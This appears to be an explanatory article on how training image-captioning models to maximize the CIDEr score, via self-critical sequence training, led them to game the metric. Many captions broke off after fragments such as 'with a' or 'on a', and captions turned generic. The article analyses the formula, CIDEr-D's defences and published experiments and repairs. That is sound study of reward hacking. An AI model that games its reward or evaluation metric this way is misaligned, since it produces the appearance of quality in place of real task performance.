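# CIDEr optimization in image captioning and the faulty captions it produced

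## Image captioning, the CIDEr score and self-critical training

Image captioning means generating a sentence that describes a picture. Researchers compare captioning systems mostly by automatic scores, because human judging is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. One such score, CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation), measures how closely a caption matches several captions that people wrote for the same picture. From late 2016, researchers also used reinforcement learning to train captioning models to maximize their CIDEr score. Scores rose sharply, but many of the new captions broke off after words such as "with a", and captions became more generic and less varied. To understand why, readers need to know what the models learned from, how CIDEr is calculated, and how training used the score to change the model.

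### The task and the COCO data

Nearly all of this work used COCO (Common Objects in Context), an image collection that Microsoft released in 2014. The collectors searched the photo site Flickr for pairs drawn from 80 object categories, to find scenes with several objects in them. Chen, Fang and colleagues then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write captions, as they describe in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015). The workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. They were told to leave out unimportant details, proper names and guesses about the past or future, and not to start sentences with "There is". A typical caption is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." Such instructions probably lead different workers to write similar, rather flat sentences, which suits a score based on similarity.

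Each image has about five reference captions, which are human-written descriptions used to judge generated ones. Chen and colleagues collected 40 for each of 5,000 test images. They kept the test references private and set up an evaluation server. Researchers upload their captions to it, and it strips the punctuation and returns the scores.

For everyday experiments, most papers use a different division of the data, which Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei made from the public images. According to the captioning paper *KENGIC* (2023), the official training set had 82,783 images and the official validation set had 40,504. Karpathy and Fei-Fei kept 5,000 of the validation images for validation, used another 5,000 for testing, and moved the rest into the training set, enlarging it to 113,287. The survey *From Show to Tell* (2021) found that most of the literature followed this "Karpathy split".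 Newer datasets with longer and more detailed captions have since taken over part of COCO's role, according to *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025).

### A model that writes word by word

The training method central to this episode comes from *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, by Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues at IBM (2016). Like most captioning models at the time, theirs had two parts. A convolutional network turned the image into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network used those numbers to write the caption one word at a time. At each step, the recurrent network took in the previous word and assigned a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of about 10,000. Later systems often replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, but they still write word by word.

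The model's vocabulary also includes a special end token (often abbreviated EOS), and the caption is complete once the model emits it. At test time, the simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable entry at every step. Beam search keeps several promising partial captions and picks the best at the end. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, so the same image can yield different captions. Self-critical training uses both greedy decoding and sampling.

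Before any reinforcement learning, the model goes through cross-entropy training, in which it learns to predict each next word of a human caption. The quantity to minimize is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t^* \mid w_1^*, \dots, w_{t-1}^*),$$

where $w_1^*, \dots, w_T^*$ are the words of the human caption and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A human word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. The end token closes every training caption and counts as a target like any other, so this stage also teaches the model where a sentence should stop.

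Cross-entropy training has two well-known weaknesses. The first, which Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, is that the model always continues from the human's previous words during training but has to continue from its own at test time. After one odd word, it is continuing from text unlike anything in its training, and errors accumulate. The second is that the loss is calculated one word at a time, while published comparisons use scores for whole captions, such as CIDEr.

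### How CIDEr scores a caption

In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed the score to measure how closely a caption resembles what people typically write, which they called consensus. The caption closest to this consensus is often not the one people pick as the best. They checked the score against human judgments of similarity.

The calculation starts by reducing words to their stems, so "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish". It then breaks each caption into n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, for $n$ from one to four. "A dog on a beach" contains five single words, four pairs, three triples and two runs of four.

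Next, every n-gram gets a weight. For an n-gram $\omega_k$ in a caption $s$ the weight is

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \; \log \frac{|I|}{|I_k|}.$$

The fraction is the term frequency, which is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the caption, $h_k(s)$, divided by the total count of n-grams in the caption. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency (idf) weight, where $|I|$ is the number of images in the dataset and $|I_k|$ is the number of images that have the n-gram in at least one reference caption. In a dataset of 100,000 images, an n-gram that appears in the reference captions of half the images has an idf weight of log 2, about 0.7, while one that appears in those of only 100 images has a weight of log 1,000, about 6.9. The weighting discounts words like "a" and "on", which fit almost any picture, in favour of words that carry information about the particular image.

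The weights of all n-grams of one length form a vector, and CIDEr compares the vector of the generated caption $c$ with that of each reference $s_j$ by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when the captions share nothing. With $m$ references in the set $S$, the score for length $n$ is the average

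$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert},$$

and the final score is the plain average over the four lengths:

$$\text{CIDEr}(c, S) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{n=1}^{4} \text{CIDEr}_n(c, S).$$

This example uses invented idf weights to compare the caption "a dog on a beach" with a single reference, "a brown dog runs on a beach". The weights are 0 for "a", 0.5 for "on", 3 for "dog" and "brown", 4 for "beach" and 5 for "runs". Raw counts are enough here because the division by caption length cancels out in the cosine. The shared words "dog", "on" and "beach" give a dot product of 9 + 0.25 + 16 = 25.25, of which "dog" and "beach" contribute 25. The word "a" is also shared but adds nothing. The vectors have lengths of about 5.02 and 7.70, so the similarity for single words is about 0.65. The captions also share two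 pairs, "on a" and "a beach", and one triple, "on a beach". They share no sequence of four words, so the last of the four scores is zero.

Omissions and additions both lower the cosine, so the caption scores lower for leaving out "brown" and "runs" and would also score lower if it added a cat. Only the longer n-grams capture grammar, which is partly why Vedantam and colleagues included them. A four-word sequence from a human caption is nearly always well formed in itself, but no term in the formula measures whether the whole sentence is.

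### CIDEr-D and its three defences

Vedantam and colleagues expected that someone would optimize a system for their score and get bad sentences. The 2015 version of their paper has a section headed "Gameability" and proposes CIDEr-D, a variant that is harder to game. Chen and colleagues adopted CIDEr-D for the COCO server and defined gaming as when a sentence that people judge to be poor tends to score well.

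The first defence in CIDEr-D is to remove stemming, so words must be in the right form to match. Under plain CIDEr, a model could write "two dog run" and get full credit for "two dogs running".

The second is a penalty for differences in length. Plain CIDEr sometimes gave higher scores to long captions that repeated words the model was confident about. CIDEr-D multiplies each comparison with a reference by a Gaussian factor, which is 1 when the two captions have the same number of words and falls as the difference grows in either direction. The Gaussian's width, $\sigma$, is 6 words, so a difference of two words leaves about 95% of the score, six leaves 61%, and twelve leaves 14%.

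A model could still get round the length penalty by repeating a word likely to be in the reference until the caption reached the right length. The third defence, clipping, caps the credit for an n-gram at the number of times it occurs in the reference. If a caption mentions "dog" three times and the reference mentions it once, only one mention earns credit. The other two lower the score because they still lengthen the caption's vector in the denominator.

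With all three changes the score for n-grams of length $n$ becomes

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c, S) = \frac{10}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c) - l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}} \; \frac{\min(g^n(c), g^n(s_j)) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert},$$

where $l$ is the number of words, and the average over the four lengths works as before. The new variant ranked captions much as the old one did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. All three defences address faults that one could foresee by looking at the formula (wrong word forms, padding, repetition), and none of them checks whether a caption is finished.

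The factor of 10 serves only to bring the numbers into the range of other scores. It makes the theoretical maximum 10, which a caption could reach only by being identical to every reference. Human captions scored far lower when Chen and colleagues compared one extra human caption per test image against the five references, with a result of 0.854. Researchers usually multiply scores by 100, so this would appear as 85.4, and they tend to write "CIDEr" when they mean CIDEr-D.

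### From a score to a training signal

CIDEr-D cannot simply replace the cross-entropy loss. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which uses the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter to decide how to change that parameter. A caption's score depends on the parameters only through the words the model outputs. A very small change to a parameter usually leaves the greedy caption and its score unchanged, while a larger one can swap one word for another and make the score jump. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it to improve the model.

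Reinforcement learning offers a way round this. Instead of the score of one caption, one maximizes the expected score of captions sampled from the model, or equivalently minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{w^s \sim p_\theta}\left[ r(w^s) \right],$$

where $w^s$ is a sampled caption and $r$ its reward, in this case CIDEr-D. The expectation does change smoothly, because the parameters set the probability of each caption. Nobody can compute it exactly, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ sequences of ten words. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates its gradient from a single sample:

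$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) \approx -r(w^s) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s).$$

Such methods are called policy gradients, where the "policy" is the model's rule for choosing the next word. They need only the value of the reward, so they work even though the reward has no useful slope.

In this raw form the method is very noisy. CIDEr-D is never negative, so updates raise the probability of every sampled caption with any overlap, including bad ones, and good captions gain on bad ones only because their updates are larger. The usual remedy is to replace $r(w^s)$ with $r(w^s) - b$, where $b$ is a baseline. Captions that score above the baseline then become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. This does not bias the estimate as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled caption, because the extra term averages out to $b \, \nabla_\theta \sum_w p_\theta(w)$, which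 is zero since probabilities always sum to 1. MIXER, the predecessor of self-critical training by Ranzato and colleagues, moved gradually from cross-entropy to REINFORCE and used the older n-gram scores BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards. Its baseline was the output of a small regression model trained to predict the reward.

### The greedy caption as baseline

Rennie and colleagues dropped the learned predictor. Their baseline is the reward of the caption $\hat{w}$ that the model itself produces at test time, normally by greedy decoding:

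$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) \approx -\left( r(w^s) - r(\hat{w}) \right) \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s).$$

In self-critical sequence training (SCST), the model produces two captions for each training image, one by greedy decoding and one by sampling. The program scores both against the reference captions, and the difference between the scores determines the direction and size of the update. The greedy caption requires one extra pass through the model. As the greedy captions improve, a sampled caption needs a higher score for the update to make it more likely.

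Suppose the sampled caption scores 1.2 and the greedy caption 1.0 (120 and 100 in the usual tables), a difference of +0.2. Suppose also that at some step the sampled word had a probability of 0.3, the greedy choice 0.5 and all other words together 0.2. The model computes these probabilities from a raw number for each word. The gradient of the loss with respect to that number is the reward difference times (probability − 1) for the sampled word, and the reward difference times the probability for any other word. This gives 0.2 × (0.3 − 1) = −0.14 for the sampled word and 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10 for the greedy one. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the sampled word's number and lowers the greedy word's. Subtracting these gradients directly from the raw numbers, with the remaining words treated as a single alternative, would raise the sampled word's probability from 0.30 to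 about 0.35 and lower the greedy word's from 0.50 to about 0.46. If the sampled caption had scored 0.8, the signs would flip and the sampled word's probability would drop to about 0.26. Real updates are far smaller and are made to millions of shared parameters.

The same factor of 0.2 applies to every word of the sampled caption because, as Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva note, the method rewards or penalizes all the tokens in a caption uniformly. If a caption is rewarded because of one well-chosen noun, training also makes its weak verb and its last words more probable. Training can sort out which words helped only over many samples.

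SCST cannot start from an untrained model, because its random strings of words would almost never match a reference. Rennie and colleagues first trained with cross-entropy, kept the version with the best CIDEr score on the validation images, and then trained it with SCST at a tenth of the initial learning rate. *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* (Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi, 2023) describes these two stages as the standard way to train a captioning model.

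A common variant changes only the baseline. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) samples several captions per image and compares each one's reward with the mean reward of the others, so the greedy caption is no longer needed. Both baselines have since been used to train language models on human preferences. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the ReMax method uses the greedy response and the RLOO method uses the mean of the other samples.

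The equations do not specify whether the end token counts as a word when computing the CIDEr-D reward. Rennie and colleagues found that they had to count it, even though the COCO server scores plain text, which has no end token. They explained why in an appendix.

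## Analysis of the formula: which captions CIDEr-D rewards

A hand calculation with one reference caption shows that counting the end token as a word can change whether an unfinished sentence outscores a finished one. Similar arithmetic explains why CIDEr-D favours plain captions over detailed ones, whether or not the end token is counted.

### A caption that stops at "on a"

This example uses the reference "a man riding a horse on a beach" and covers only pairs of words. The idf weights are illustrative: 1 for "a man", 3 for "man riding", 2 for "riding a", 3 for "a horse", 4 for "horse on", 1 for "on a" and 3 for "a beach". Their squares add to 49, so the reference's vector has length 7. The scores below leave out CIDEr-D's constant factor of 10.

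Suppose a model stops after "a man riding a horse". All four pairs match and their squares add up to 23, so the cosine is 23 / (√23 × 7), or 0.685. The caption is three words shorter than the reference, which multiplies the score by 0.882 and leaves 0.60. If the model adds "on a" and then stops, the matching squares add up to 40 and the cosine rises to 0.904. The caption is now one word short, which lowers the score by only 1.4%, to 0.89.

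Naming the place raises the score only if the place is right. "On a beach" would score 1. "On a street", if "a street" also weighs 3, matches nothing new and lengthens the caption's vector to 7, so the score falls to 40/49, or 0.82. If the model gives "beach" a probability $p$, finishing the sentence with it has an expected score of $p + 0.82(1-p)$. This beats the 0.89 for stopping at "a" only when $p$ is above about 41%. If the model gives "beach" a probability of 35% and every other word less, stopping at "a" has the highest expected score.

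The threshold does not depend much on the chosen weights. If everything before the noun matches, and leaving length aside, it is

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{1 + x}},$$

where $x$ is the squared weight of the noun's pair divided by the total squared weight of the pairs before it. This is always below one half, and lower for rarer nouns. In the example $x$ is 9/40 and the threshold 47%, which the length penalty brings down to 41%. If "horse on" weighed 1 instead of 4, stopping at "horse" would score 0.73, stopping at "on a" 0.85 and the wrong noun 0.74, with a threshold of 42%.

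With several references, a caption that stops before the noun can score higher than one that includes it, even when the model has identified the correct noun. Suppose two of five people wrote "beach" and the other three each chose a different noun, say "shore", "coast" and "seafront", all with the same weight. Ending the caption with "beach", the best noun available, then scores 0.890 on average, while stopping at "on a" scores 0.891. If three of the five had agreed on a noun, including it would have scored clearly higher than stopping.

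Leaving off the final noun lowers a caption's score when the noun is easy to guess. In *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, Li, Chen and Liu (2019) printed several captions of a bathroom whose five references all mention a shower. "A bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a" scored 1.87, and the same caption with "shower" at the end scored 2.46. These figures add CIDEr to SPICE, a score that compares the objects, attributes and relations named in the captions. The formula therefore favours dangling endings only where the next word is uncertain or the people who wrote the references disagree about it.

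### Why the defences against gaming do not stop it

CIDEr-D already had three protections against gaming. One is the removal of stemming, which does not help here because every word in "on a" has the right form. Another is clipping, which acts only on excess repetition. Both captions contain "on a" once and "a" three times, so clipping would take effect only if the model wrote "on a on a".

The length penalty makes the problem worse, and Li and colleagues attribute the odd endings to it. A short caption loses score, and the model can recover some of the loss by adding common phrases, which carry little weight and often match. In the example, this explanation applies mainly to the last word, "a". Adding it after "on" raises the cosine by just over 1% and the length factor by about 4%. Most of the gain from adding "on" comes from matching "horse on".

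Unmatched padding does little harm to the single-word score. Suppose the model ends with "with a" and the reference has no "with". If "with" weighs 0.5 and "horse" 3, the unmatched "with" lengthens the caption's vector by at most 1.4%, and "a" adds almost nothing. If the two extra words take the caption from three words short of the reference to one word short, the length factor rises by 12%. The same ending could lower the word-pair score much more, because "horse with" is a rarer combination and would also fail to match. Padding therefore raises the overall score only if enough of it matches, so stock phrases such as "on a" and "with a" are the obvious candidates. Hu and colleagues point out that such fragments match part of almost any set of references.

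The same penalty encourages repetition when references are long. In *CIDEr-R*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) trained a captioning model with SCST on #PraCegoVer, a collection of Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram. Each image has one reference, and the references average 37.8 words (standard deviation 26.8), compared with 10.5 words (standard deviation 2.2) for COCO captions. The model wrote captions that began "foto aérea aérea aérea" ("aerial aerial aerial photo") and then repeated the word for "houses".

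Clipping was meant to stop captions from gaining score by repeating words, but it is too weak to offset the length penalty when references are long. Against a 38-word reference, a 20-word caption keeps only about 1% of its score. Suppose the model writes every word twice and the reference contains each matching word once. Clipping gives no credit for the second copies, and the magnitude of the caption's vector doubles, so the single-word similarity halves. But the length factor rises from 1% to 95%. On COCO, an eight-word caption loses only about 5% against a ten-word reference, so doubling the words would gain far too little. Dos Santos and colleagues did not see this problem in their models trained on COCO.

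### Counting the end token as a word

We now add the end token to every caption, including the reference, and treat it as a word, which creates a new pair at the end of each caption. We give a noun followed by the end token a weight of 4, and "a" followed by the end token a weight of 11, assuming that no reference ends in "a".

The high figure of 11 comes from the released code. In the published formula, the weight of an n-gram that no reference contains is undefined, because the formula divides by the number of images containing it, which is zero. Lin and Vedantam's *Source code for xmodaler.scorer.cider* treats any unseen n-gram as if it occurred in one image, which gives it the highest possible weight, the logarithm of the number of images. For the 113,287 training images of the Karpathy split, that is 11.6. The maximum varies with the collection, and Vedantam warns users of the original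 evaluation code that computing the weights from a single image makes every score zero.

With the extra pair, the squares of the reference's weights add up to 65. The caption that stops at "on a" still matches only 40 of that, while its own total jumps from 40 to 161 because of the unmatched pair worth 11. The results for all four captions are:

| Caption | End token not counted | End token counted |
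|---|---|---|
| a man riding a horse | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| a man riding a horse on a | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| a man riding a horse on a street | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| a man riding a horse on a beach | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even a caption that ends with the wrong noun now scores higher than one that stops at "on a", so finishing the sentence is better no matter how uncertain the noun is. Any weight above about 4.8 for the unseen pair would have the same effect. On COCO, the weight would stay above that level even if several hundred images had a reference ending in "a".

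The end token has no weight as a single word, because it occurs in every reference and the logarithm of 1 is zero. It affects the score only through the longer n-grams that contain it. "On a" and "horse on a", each followed by the end token, are also unseen, so the three-word and four-word scores penalize the fragment as well. This assumes that the program includes the token both when it computes the idf weights and when it scores captions, and not all published programs do.

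"A man riding a horse" is complete and true, but in both columns of the table it scores below the caption that puts the man on a street. Counting the end token removes the reward for leaving a caption unfinished, but in this example guessing a place still scores higher than omitting it.

These figures also follow the code in using raw n-gram counts, whereas the published formula first divides each count by the number of n-grams in the caption. The division cancels out in plain CIDEr, but not in CIDEr-D, where it comes before the clipping step. The published formula would give the fragment 0.76 without the end token, below the 0.82 for the wrong noun. The incentive to stop at "on a" therefore depends on using raw counts, at least among pairs of words. Vedantam and colleagues describe clipping as a limit on the number of occurrences, so the code probably does what they intended.

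### Why averaging favours common content

CIDEr-D favors plain captions because it averages similarity over the references. Suppose a caption's vector of single words has length 6 and the caption matches four of five references exactly. The fifth reference has one more word, "brown", with a weight of 3. If the model leaves "brown" out, the caption's similarity is 1 with four references and 0.89 with the fifth, for an average of 0.98. If it includes the word, the similarity is 1 with the fifth and 0.89 with the other four, and the average drops to 0.92. Including "brown" raises the score only if at least three of the five references mention it, so in this simplified case the score works like a majority vote.

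Real references overlap much less, and this lowers the bar. If the references' vectors are about equally long, adding a word raises the average cosine when the share of references containing it is above

$$\frac{m}{1 + \sqrt{1 + x}}.$$

Here $m$ is the proportion of the caption's squared weight that matches an average reference, and $x$ is the squared weight of the new word divided by that of the rest of the caption. When everything else matches, "brown" must appear in 47% of the references to avoid lowering the score. When half matches, it must appear in 24%, so one reference in five is still too few. A rarer word with a weight of 7 would need 39% and 20%, so in the second case appearing in one reference in five would leave the score about the same. The idf weights therefore weaken the preference for words that most references use, but don't remove it. This preference is weakest for runs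 of three or four words, because so few of them match any reference that copying one from a single describer can raise the score.

Any detail the model adds also has to be correct. If the model assigns an 80% probability to a dog being brown, and two of the five reference captions mention the colour, "brown" will match only 32% of the references on average. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a trade-off between risk and reward. Adding "red" to a caption that mentions a car improves it when the colour is right, but does a lot of harm when the car is actually blue.

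Chen and colleagues compared one human caption with others for the same image and found that people almost always write "elephant" when one is present, but use adjectives such as "bright" inconsistently. Their model gives each word a fixed probability that a person will use it when it fits the image, independently of what the others write. If that probability is 20%, all five references omit the word for about a third of the images it fits. For those images, CIDEr-D scores the correct word the same as a false one of equal weight.

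*Generating Diverse and Meaningful Captions* (2018) criticizes all n-gram scores for focusing on common n-grams and ignoring the richness of human expression. It finds a similar fault in SPICE, which does not count n-grams but is still more likely to penalize rare or detailed content than common concepts, and so encourages "safe" captions. Any score based on agreement with a handful of references probably has this problem to some degree.

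### How a generated caption can outscore a human one

A model's captions can resemble human captions more closely than another person's would, because each person describes an image in their own way, while a model can produce wording typical of many descriptions.

Under plain CIDEr, a model's caption can score higher than the average human caption. If the vectors of all possible human captions of an image are scaled to length 1 and $\mu$ is their average, then a caption's expected similarity to a human reference is the dot product of its own scaled vector with $\mu$. This averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ for a randomly chosen human caption. The maximum is $\lVert\mu\rVert$, for a caption pointing in the same direction as $\mu$, and it is larger because $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is below 1 whenever people differ. If two human captions have an average similarity of 0.25, the maximum is 0.5, twice the typical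 human score. There may be no sentence exactly in that direction, but a model can beat the human average without reaching the maximum.

Devlin and colleagues showed the effect on COCO without training a caption generator. For each test image, they found the most similar training images, typically 50 to 200, and pooled their captions. They then chose the caption with the highest average CIDEr-D similarity to the others in the pool, excluding outliers. With five references per image, the chosen captions scored 0.886, compared with 0.854 for human captions. With 40 references, the scores were 0.916 and 0.910.

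People wrote all of these captions, though for other pictures, so machine-made sentence fragments cannot explain the result. Human judges rated the chosen caption better than one written for the image in only 6.3% of cases and equal to it in another 20.2%. These findings are good evidence that typical wording is enough to outscore captions written for the image on CIDEr-D. They also show that a higher score does not mean the captions are better.

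A caption with a dangling ending can also outscore a complete one written by a person. Li and colleagues cite "a red fire hydrant in the snow with a", which scored 2.57, while a human caption for the same picture, "a fire hydrant and sign covered in snow", scored 2.10 despite mentioning the sign. A few chosen examples cannot show how common this is. But *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021), which compared captions from four systems with human ones, also found that most automatic metrics ranked the human captions near the bottom, contrary to its human raters.

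### What people like and what is typical of people

Vedantam and colleagues were open about rewarding typical captions, which they called "human-like" to distinguish them from captions that humans like. When they collected 50 descriptions per image for their own test data, they asked workers to write ones that other people were also likely to give.

Vedantam and colleagues tested the distinction with two tasks. In one, workers saw an image with two captions and chose the better description. In the other, workers saw no image and chose which of two sentences was more similar to a human caption. The two tasks often had different winners, and the researchers noted that people choosing the better description often favoured the longer sentence.

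In one example of typicality, they ranked 48 human captions of a man fishing by each caption's CIDEr score against the other 47. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" came first. "A lone fisherman in a rowboat on an empty lake" came last, one place below the garbled "A man is rowing a man in a river". The last two swapped places when CIDEr-D was calculated on single words only.

CIDEr-trained captions can be too plain or unfinished, and these faults have different causes. A plain caption is typical of what people write, even if people would prefer a more informative one, so CIDEr rewards it as its designers intended. A caption ending in "on a" is neither typical nor liked. It scores well because matching short runs of words is an imperfect way to measure similarity between sentences. A better similarity measure could in principle fix the unfinished captions, but would not by itself make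 captions more specific.

### What the formula cannot settle

The tests that Vedantam and colleagues used to support CIDEr could not have revealed the problem with endings, because the captions came from people and from five older systems that had not been trained to maximize CIDEr. With 48 references, CIDEr agreed with human judgments of similarity on 84% of caption pairs in their main photo collection, more than the other metrics they tested. On pairs with one human and one machine-made caption, however, CIDEr's agreement was 92.1%, the lowest of the four metrics compared, while METEOR's was 96.4%.

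Arithmetic also cannot show that a model will learn to write the captions that score well. SCST can reinforce only what the model samples, and after cross-entropy training a model should almost never emit the end token after "a", because human captions hardly ever end that way. If one in 10,000 sampled captions ended that way, a pass through the Karpathy training images with one sample each would produce about 11 examples. The update would make each of these captions more likely only if it outscored the model's greedy caption. It would then also raise the probability of the end token, because the model samples that token like any other, even if the reward does not count it as a word.

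Whether such rare events become frequent depends on the learning rate, the length of training and how quickly the model gets better at naming the right noun. The real reward also combines four n-gram lengths and about five references, which rarely match as closely as the ones above. When Hu and colleagues trained models without the end token, about half of the test captions had dangling endings.

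## Controlled training runs: higher scores and unfinished captions

Only training a model can show whether it learns to write captions that end in "on a". In several experiments, researchers scored the same model before and after CIDEr training. On COCO, the score rose by ten points or more, but in one set of runs nearly half of the captions also broke off mid-phrase.

### One starting model, several rewards

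Rennie and colleagues' headline result was to raise the best CIDEr score on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7. The systems on the server can differ in much more than their reward, so this gain is weak evidence of what CIDEr training does by itself.

In another experiment, they took a model that scored 90.9 on CIDEr after cross-entropy training and continued training it with SCST, using one metric at a time as the reward. With CIDEr as the reward, the CIDEr score rose to 106.3, and the scores on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR rose too. BLEU counts matching n-grams, ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two captions share in the same order, and METEOR matches single words and gives credit for synonyms.

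Training on METEOR, by contrast, lowered CIDEr to 80.5, ten points below the starting model's score. METEOR gives more weight to including the reference caption's words than to leaving out extra ones, so this reward probably encouraged padding, which CIDEr-D penalizes.

Training on each metric gave the best score on that metric, but training on CIDEr also raised the other scores considerably. Rennie and colleagues tried combining metrics and got no better overall results, so they concentrated on CIDEr. Most later captioning papers did the same.

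The broad improvement was a reasonable argument for CIDEr. If a model had merely exploited a quirk in one formula, its other scores might well have dropped, as CIDEr did in the METEOR run. But all four metrics measure overlap with the same reference captions, so a trick that adds overlap can raise all four scores.

### The note in the appendix

Rennie and colleagues had already encountered a similar trick. They report in an appendix that when they left the end token out of the reward, fragments such as "with a" dominated the gains in the metric.

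They began counting the end token as a word, and they write that this "completely resolved" the problem. The note gives no figures for how many captions were affected or how much the scores changed.

The note implies that the published models were trained with the remedy in place. If so, dangling endings explain little or none of the rise from 90.9 to 106.3, and CIDEr training can raise the score substantially without them.

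### Nearly half of the captions unfinished

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, counted the dangling endings. They trained two captioning models on 82,783 COCO images. The simpler model received each image as a single list of 2,048 numbers. The other used attention to weigh 196 regions of the image differently for each word of the caption. They trained both models first with cross-entropy and then with SCST, using CIDEr as the reward.

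Neither model produced unfinished captions after cross-entropy training. After SCST, 46.4% of the simpler model's captions and 43.7% of the attention model's ended in phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a".

Guo and colleagues printed four examples with their CIDEr scores:

| Caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| a tall building with a clock tower with a | 160.1 |
| a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a | 146.5 |
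| a person holding a cell phone in a | 132.4 |
| a bow of soup with carrots and a | 118.5 |

All four beat the simpler model's average of 101.8, and all would be complete descriptions without their last two words (apart from "bow", presumably for "bowl"). The model described the main content and then started a phrase it did not finish.

Guo and colleagues also sent the attention model's captions to the COCO server, which scored them against 40 references per image. The captions scored 109.3 on CIDEr, and 72.7% of them had dangling endings. The researchers do not explain why this rate was so much higher than 43.7%. The larger number of references cannot be the reason, because the server uses references only to score captions that the model has already generated. A different saved version of the model or a different decoding method might explain the increase.

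### How much of the gain came from the endings

Guo and colleagues deleted the endings from the finished captions and recalculated the scores to estimate how much the endings had contributed. The table shows the results for the attention model and two repaired versions described below.

| Attention model | Dangling endings | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0% | 95.1 | 24.8 |
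| SCST | 43.7% | 105.7 | 25.2 |
| SCST, endings deleted | 0% | 100.8 | 24.1 |
| SCST, only four-word sequences from training captions | 0% | 102.0 | 25.6 |
| SCST, only words a language model finds likely | 0% | 105.9 | 25.4 |

SCST had raised CIDEr by 10.6 points, and deleting the unfinished endings removed 4.9 of those points, or 46%. For the simpler model, the gain was 12.0 points and the loss was 5.7, or 48%. Averaged over only the captions that had such endings, the loss was about 11 or 12 points per caption. This effect is much smaller than in the hand calculation, where adding "on a" raised the score by nearly half, but that calculation used a single reference that matched almost perfectly.

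The endings raised scores on the other metrics too. BLEU rose by 3.1 points with SCST and fell by 1.5 when the endings were removed. METEOR rose by only 0.4 and then fell by 1.1, to below the score of the model trained without reinforcement learning. With the endings included, scores improved on every metric, as they had in the experiment that made CIDEr the usual reward, even though more than four in ten captions were unfinished.

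The figure of nearly half is only a rough measure of how much the gain depended on dangling endings. Deleting "on a" from the skateboard caption shows what the caption scores without those words, but not what the model would have written if training had never rewarded stopping there. It might have continued to "on a ramp" and scored higher than the shortened caption, so the deletion probably exaggerates the role of the endings. Hu and colleagues compared models trained with and without the end token in the reward and found that leaving it out raised scores by up to 4.1 points.

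The deletion could also understate the problem, because it removes only the last words and leaves in anything else the model learned to write to raise its score. Guo and colleagues give a single score for each model and do not indicate how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

### Restricting which words the model may sample

Guo and colleagues left the reward unchanged and restricted what the model could sample during reinforcement learning. They collected every four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the COCO training captions. At each step, the model could choose only a word that formed one of these sequences with the three words before it. This cut the number of choices from more than 9,000 to 56 on average. They also tried the same rule with three-word sequences.

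The rule prevents dangling endings only if its sequences include the end token, because "tower with a" is normal in the middle of a caption. With the token included, the model can stop after those words only if at least five training captions also end with them. This holds even if the reward is calculated without the end token.

A second version of the repair used a small language model trained on the COCO captions. The repair allowed a word only if the model's probability for it, given all the preceding words, met a threshold. The threshold was 0.005% for the first word and doubled with each word, reaching about 2.6% by the tenth, so later words had to be more predictable.

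Both repairs kept the model from sampling unfinished captions during training, and both eliminated the dangling endings even though the reward still favoured them. This supports the explanation that SCST spreads unfinished captions by reinforcing the few that the model happens to sample.

CIDEr training can also raise scores without producing such endings. The attention model scored 95.1 after cross-entropy training. After CIDEr training, it scored 100.4 with the three-word rule, 102.0 with the four-word rule and 105.9 with the language model. The last score was as high as that of the ordinary SCST model, which produced fragments.

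That match did not hold on the COCO server, where the ordinary SCST model had a CIDEr score of 109.3, the four-word version 104.7 and the language-model version 104.3. Choosing a system by CIDEr on the server would have favored the ordinary model, which left 72.7% of its captions unfinished. The language-model version had the highest METEOR score, 33.9, compared with 32.9 for the ordinary model.

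These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of the sampling rule, because Guo and colleagues' method also sampled ten captions per image and updated the model on the one with the highest reward, which ordinary SCST does not do. Some of the repaired models' score may come from this change. Guo and colleagues report that their full method trained almost twice as fast as ordinary SCST.

### What volunteers preferred

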